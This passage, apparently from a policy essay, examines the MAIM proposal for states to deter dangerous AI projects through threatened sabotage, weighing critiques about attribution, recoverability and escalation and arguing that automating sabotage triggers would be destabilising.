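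*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adds that researchers could automate their work gradually, so that no single step clearly crosses the line. It also argues that the proposal is partly circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. *Refining MAIM* suggests drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would reduce false alarms but delay some of AI's benefits.

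Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, such as clear red lines, reliable attribution and assured retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, so it does not depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who attacked. They are right that sabotage can stop a project whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur. But the victim will still want to know who did it, and what happens next depends heavily on whom it blames. It may blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage.

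Sabotage may also be too weak to deter anyone. *Refining MAIM* points out that developers could restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and that Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have hit. It also describes tabletop exercises its author had seen, in which the United States and China kept sabotaging each other, which slowed both sides' AI projects but stopped neither. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr 2025, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja) argues that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If so, the threat of sabotage gives the state little reason to stop.

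A mistaken penalty is tolerable if it is mild and the victim can recover, but the threat of such a penalty is also easier to ignore. States may therefore turn to harsher measures. *Refining MAIM* predicts threats against targets outside AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if covert sabotage stopped working, only threats of missile attack would remain, and that these would be unstable. One of the RAND critics argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could make the threat credible without nuclear weapons. Once the response involves nuclear weapons, it is no longer reversible, and the comparison with nuclear alerts becomes much closer.

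Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival, because it could push the rival towards less risky research or make it spend money on defences. They add that early, limited sabotage would show how seriously other states took the matter. They also argue that the danger of acting on poor intelligence comes from the race itself, since frightened states would attack each other's projects without any agreed framework. This is a reasonable defence of letting governments make graded threats. It does not justify automating them, because if a program launched a limited attack by mistake, it would send a message that no government intended.

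According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side being able to both see and sabotage the other's work. An automatic trigger could make the sabotage more certain, but it would not help a state see its rival's work.

### Rare violations, fast reactions and commitment

Real violations would probably be rare, as real nuclear attacks are. Suppose a program checks 1,000 AI projects a year and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, while one project every ten years commits a violation. The program would produce about 100 false findings for each true one. That would be acceptable if each finding led only to a request for an explanation, but very dangerous if it led to an attack on a data centre. Nobody could measure the error rate well, because there are no confirmed violations to test the program on.

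Tight coupling is dangerous even when penalties are mild, if each side's penalty automatically triggers the other's. States have more freedom here than in nuclear warning, because they can delay their response without missiles landing in the meantime. A program could block an intruder immediately, and people could then take a day to investigate before deciding on any counter-attack. This would break the loop even if the other side refused to do the same.

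A state may still be tempted to remove the delay. Sabotage invites retaliation, so a rival may doubt that a leader would order it. Automation would make the threat more credible, as it might for a nuclear threat. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automated sabotage might appeal to such states for the same reason.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the red lines can stay somewhat ambiguous, with governments clarifying them through talks. People can apply a vague line by judging unexpected cases as they arise, but a program needs definite criteria. If a state published those criteria, a rival could stay just below the threshold. If the state kept them secret, a rival could set off the response without knowing it had crossed a line, as an American commander who had never heard of Perimeter might have done.
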